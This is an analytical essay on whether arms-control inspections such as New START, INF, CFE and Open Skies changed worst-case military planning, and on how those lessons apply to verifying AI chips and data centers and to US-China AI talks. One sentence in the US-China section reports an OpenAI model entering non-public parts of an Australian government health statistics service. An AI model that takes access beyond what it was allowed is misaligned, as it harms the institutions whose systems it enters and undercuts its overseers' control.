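New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, which satellites can't do. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. If Russia had secretly overloaded 20 percent of its missiles, inspectors checking ten missiles at random each year would have had an 89 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year (1 − 0.8^10). If Russia had overloaded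 only 5 percent, the chance would have been 40 percent. The inspections were therefore much better at ruling out large violations, which would have mattered most, than small ones.

### What planners said they gained

General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators in 2010 that without New START the United States would quickly lose insight into Russian forces and would have to use "worst-case analyses" to decide how large its own forces should be. Chilton was supporting a treaty his government had just signed, so he had reason to stress its benefits. Still, his testimony is the most direct evidence available on whether transparency changed worst-case planning. It supports a temporary effect much better than a lasting one, because he expected planners to return to the worst case as soon as the information stopped.

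A 2012 Pentagon report to Congress examined what Russia could gain by cheating on New START or suddenly abandoning it. It found that Russia couldn't gain a militarily significant advantage, mainly because enough American submarines would survive any attack. The Pentagon was still analyzing the worst case even though American inspectors were visiting Russian bases at the time. It also kept spare warheads that it could load onto American missiles if relations worsened.

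Inspections didn't even persuade everyone to lower their estimates of Soviet missile numbers. When the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to declare its missiles, it listed about 650 SS-20s. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated considerably more, and some senators suspected a hidden reserve. American inspectors had lived at Votkinsk for about a year before national estimates stopped describing Gorbachev's moves as tactical, so if the inspections changed how analysts judged Soviet intentions, they did so slowly.

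Open Skies mattered less to American planners, who already had better pictures from their own satellites, than to European countries with few satellites or none. By 2020 members had flown more than 1,500 missions, and any member could buy copies of the images. This gave allies evidence they could discuss openly, whereas the United States often kept its satellite photographs secret.

*The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, credits New START and the INF, Open Skies and CFE treaties with making the security environment more predictable. The testimony supports that claim as it applies to the number of Russian weapons. The treaties' contribution to predictability is more doubtful where political change was already making old forecasts useless.

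### The Soviet collapse as a rival explanation

American and Russian forces shrank greatly in the 1990s, when inspections were most frequent. The inspections don't explain the timing well, because Moscow and Washington had both announced cuts before the CFE and START treaties took effect. Gorbachev announced large unilateral cuts in December 1988. In September 1989, American intelligence agencies judged that they would have significantly more warning of an attack in Europe than they had thought in 1984. In August 1990, the United States announced plans to cut its forces by about a quarter. The CFE Treaty, which opened Soviet tank forces to inspection, took effect only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and START took effect in 1994.

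The United States and the Soviet Union made some of their deepest nuclear cuts without being able to verify each other's compliance. In September 1991, shortly after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad. Gorbachev responded with similar promises within days. Bush had a particular reason to hurry, because he wanted Soviet warheads under central control before the country broke apart. Even so, the episode suggests that a change in political relations could do more than inspections.

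*Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes the same change from Washington's side. As relations with Russia became less hostile, policymakers worried less about nuclear war and more about proliferation, terrorism and civil violence. Many former supporters of binding treaties came to prefer voluntary transparency and practical projects to secure weapons, because these seemed faster.

Planners had the most reason to give up worst-case planning toward Moscow in the early 1990s. They accepted that Russia was weaker and friendlier, but they still planned for the possibility that this would change. NATO's 1991 strategy declared that the threat of a full-scale surprise attack on all fronts had effectively gone, but it also said the alliance had to take Soviet military power into account even in a friendly relationship. The Pentagon's 1994 review of nuclear policy kept enough extra warheads to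 rebuild the force if reform in Russia failed.

The treaties probably made some cuts easier to defend and harder to reverse. A minister who wants to scrap tanks can point to a neighbor's declared and inspected reductions. CFE members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons, many of them in countries that had recently been enemies and didn't yet trust one another. But no one can know what would have happened without inspections, and an army short of money would have scrapped much of this equipment eventually.

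### Secret weapons and exposed weaknesses

The Soviet biological weapons program is the best evidence for planners who distrust treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned these weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its program, partly under a civilian pharmaceutical organization called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible.

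American officials suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program but had little idea of its scale. They learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Pasechnik and later defectors said the program employed tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

This was mainly a failure of a treaty without transparency, so it is weaker evidence against inspections than their critics sometimes imply. British and American experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 left convinced that the program was offensive, even though their hosts tried to mislead them. They had Pasechnik's account to guide them. Without it, they might have seen only fermenters and vaccine research, since equipment for making vaccines can also grow agents for weapons.

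Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, was part of a Soviet delegation that visited American sites that December. He had believed that the United States was hiding a program of its own. By his later account, the abandoned buildings convinced him that it had no such program, but military officials still wanted a report saying it did. Alibek defected the next year, so he had reason to present himself favorably. If his account is accurate, the visit corrected his own estimate but didn't change the conclusion those officials wanted.

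Even honest treaty data could leave out a great deal. Before signing the CFE Treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and other weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. The move was legal, but Western officials saw it as evasion. In 1990 Washington learned that Moscow had supplied East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria with SS-23 missiles, a type banned under the INF Treaty, without mentioning them during the negotiations. The new East German government disclosed its missiles, which inspectors had never found.

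Transparency can also harm the country that provides it. In 2016 Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that the Open Skies Treaty gave Russia valuable intelligence on American bases, ports and infrastructure. Its supporters answered that commercial satellite companies already sold similar images. That argument has become stronger as satellites have improved, though aircraft crews can choose their route and fly under clouds.

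Exposing weakness can do even more harm. Khrushchev rejected President Eisenhower's original open skies proposal in 1955 as a form of spying. With only four ICBMs in 1961, he depended on Americans thinking he had many more. That October, a Pentagon official announced that the United States knew it was far ahead. Americans had less reason to fear a surprise attack, but Khrushchev could no longer use a bluff that had helped protect him. A year later he was putting missiles in Cuba, and some historians think the exposed gap was one of his reasons.

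### Coe and Vaynman on why agreements are rare

Two states would both save money by limiting their weapons, but they usually don't. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring is the main obstacle. It has to reveal enough for each state to be sure that the other is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state being monitored. For some weapons, no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

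Suppose a limit would benefit a country by 10 units. If the country secretly broke the limit, it would gain 20 if undetected and lose 10 if caught. It will comply only if the chance of getting caught is at least two in three, the point at which the expected gain from cheating (20 × 1/3) equals the expected loss (10 × 2/3). It will accept monitoring only if what its rival learns does less than 10 units of harm. The table applies both conditions to invented figures for two kinds of weapon.

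| Monitoring | Silo missiles: chance of catching a cheat | Silo missiles: harm from exposure | Frontier AI: chance of catching a cheat | Frontier AI: harm from exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 70% | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| Visits to declared sites | 85% | 3 | 50% | 6 |
| Inspections anywhere | 95% | 12 | 80% | 15 |

Satellites alone, or visits to declared sites, can catch enough cheating on a missile agreement without doing more harm than the agreement is worth. Neither would catch enough cheating on an AI agreement, and the only level of monitoring that would does more harm than the agreement is worth. A government might reject that level of monitoring even if it fully intended to comply.

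Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq after the 1991 war, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that failures of arms control in these cases account for almost 40 percent of all the world's arming over two centuries. In an online appendix, they extend the model to let both sides arm and find that the main results hold. But governments rarely write down why they refused an inspection, and a government that wants to cheat can use the excuse that inspectors would be spies. The theory also assumes that states want to save the cost of arming, but an army whose budget depends on the rivalry may not want to.

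Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the trade-off is worse for technologies that have many military and civilian uses. Long-range rockets have only a few uses, so an inspector at a rocket plant sees little besides rockets. An inspector checking a limit on battleships sees everything else in the shipyard, which would have been a difficulty for the British and German talks before 1914. AI is more like battleships in this respect, because a data center may hold bank records, a company's unreleased model and military work in the same building.

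### After New START expired

New START's transparency ended well before the treaty did. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and a month later a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The diplomat soon added that Russia would still announce test launches under a 1988 agreement.

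This partly tests Chilton's prediction. In its last full exchange of data, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. Satellites could still count missiles, but Russia could have added one warhead to each of its nearly 500 missiles, increasing its total by almost a third, without building anything new that satellites could see. The State Department told Congress in January 2025 that it couldn't confirm Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout 2024. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. The department's estimate had become less certain, but it did not assume that Russia had added warheads to every missile.

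New START expired on February 5, 2026, ending the last limits on American and Russian long-range weapons. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to avoid anything drastic for six months while the two governments talked. They saw little agreement about what a new treaty might contain.

American force plans had begun to change before New START expired. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission recommended preparing to load some or all of the spare warheads. The Navy had disabled four missile tubes on each of 14 submarines to meet the treaty's limits, and in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to make tubes usable again, though none of the money could be committed before March 2026. But the commission was worried about facing China and Russia at once, and China's arsenal would have grown whether or not the treaty survived. The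 changes are therefore weak evidence that losing information about Russia made planners more pessimistic.

There is little public evidence of what the treaty's expiry has changed. Neither government seems to have published a higher estimate of the other's forces since February and attributed it to the loss of the treaty. The estimates and war plans that would show such a change are secret, so Chilton may yet turn out to be right. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) reports that Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed Washington for the expiry and said the United States had declared itself ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the envoy was assigning blame. He seems to have meant the spare warheads that Americans regard as a precaution, which a planner who judges by capabilities would also treat as a threat.

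On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no talks on limiting weapons, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) noted, China has little reason to accept limits while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Xi did omit from his speech China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But one speech is weak evidence of a new policy, especially since Trump said the same morning that the Chinese were asking the United States to cut 2,000 weapons.

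### Proposals to verify AI compute

Several recent papers adapt these methods to AI. They focus on chips and data centers because these are physical objects that someone has to make, ship and power.

Chip records would work somewhat like the lists of missiles under START. Manufacturers would give each chip a unique identity and record every change of owner. Inspectors could then visit a data center and compare the chips inside with the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of the entrances that chips pass through, and cites START's rules as a precedent. It considers this highly feasible within two years, partly because data centers already have fences and cameras. International inspectors could also install their own cameras to see whether anyone removed or modified the chips. The paper also considers estimating a site's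 chips from its electricity use, but this is difficult when old and new chips share a building.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have inspectors check chip use continuously at declared sites. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data rapidly, so the operators might have to limit the connections between them. The chips could then still run finished models but would be poor at training new ones. If the inspectors still weren't satisfied, the operators would have to switch the chips off. The draft compares this to American slaughterhouses, which can't operate without a government inspector present. But the agreement is meant to stop dangerous training altogether, so it would require far more access than a planner would need for a better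 estimate.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests finding secret data centers through satellite and infrared images, records from companies that supply cooling and power equipment, inspections of suspicious sites, and checks of building plans for hidden rooms, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency makes at nuclear plants. Auditors could also question odd claims about spending, such as an AI company saying it used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Most of these methods would work poorly if a developer spread its chips over many small sites, but whistleblowers and records of who owns each chip could still reveal those sites.

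These methods could narrow an estimate. In the earlier example of a rival's training compute, reliable records of the number and type of chips would lower the cautious figure from 108,000 H100-equivalents to about 85,000. Continuous checks on how the chips were used could bring it close to the middle estimate of 48,000, provided there were no secret sites.

But small errors matter much more for chips than for missiles. New START allowed 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so a 1 percent error would have hidden seven, too few to change the balance. If a country owned the equivalent of 3 million H100 chips, the same error would hide 30,000, which is within the tens of thousands that Somala and Bye think a frontier training run requires. A verification system as accurate as New START's could therefore still miss the project that planners feared most.

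Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to undo than cheating on a missile treaty. Inspectors who find an illegal missile can watch its destruction, but if they discovered a secret training run three months late, the developer might already have copies of the model in several places. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte and fits on a thumb-sized drive. Monitoring the entrances for chips wouldn't stop someone from carrying the model out, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doesn't cover monitoring network traffic to keep a model from leaving.

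The inspectors would also miss much of what outsiders already can't observe, such as better algorithms and military fine-tuning. They would have to examine the code to see the algorithms, and companies would fiercely resist that. Even a complete list of Chinese chips wouldn't show whether commanders trusted the software, whether it worked in combat, or what the government meant to do with it.

Access would also create dangers, because a map of a country's largest data centers, with their power and cooling systems, could also serve as a list of targets for sabotage. War on the Rocks applied Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and added that nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A country that expects to win a lasting monopoly on advanced AI has no similar reason to accept a stalemate. This objection is weaker if Chinese developers keep catching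 up within months.

Governments could start with less intrusive trial inspections of data centers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests such trials and treats monitoring data centers as strictly as nuclear plants as an eventual aspiration. Trials would show how much inspectors could learn without seeing model weights or customers' data, a question now answered mostly by guesswork.

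### The US-China talks on AI

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other of accidents. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Days later, Trump and Xi approved a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

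Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Two months later, on November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments hadn't announced a date for the next round or said who would staff the channel. It mentioned an OpenAI model that had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June. If a model did the same to a Chinese agency, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a prompt warning could prevent a dangerous mistake. Neither government has said whether such an incident would justify using the channel.

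Bessent expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither. No account of a November round seems to have appeared by early December, though Trump said after meeting Xi in Shenzhen that they had agreed AI guardrails were good.

The incident channel would do little to narrow American estimates of Chinese AI, because it would cover failures but not chips, training runs or military uses. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the two governments might begin by exchanging limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could slow even that. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents, but the first American inspectors didn't arrive at Soviet missile bases until 17 years later.
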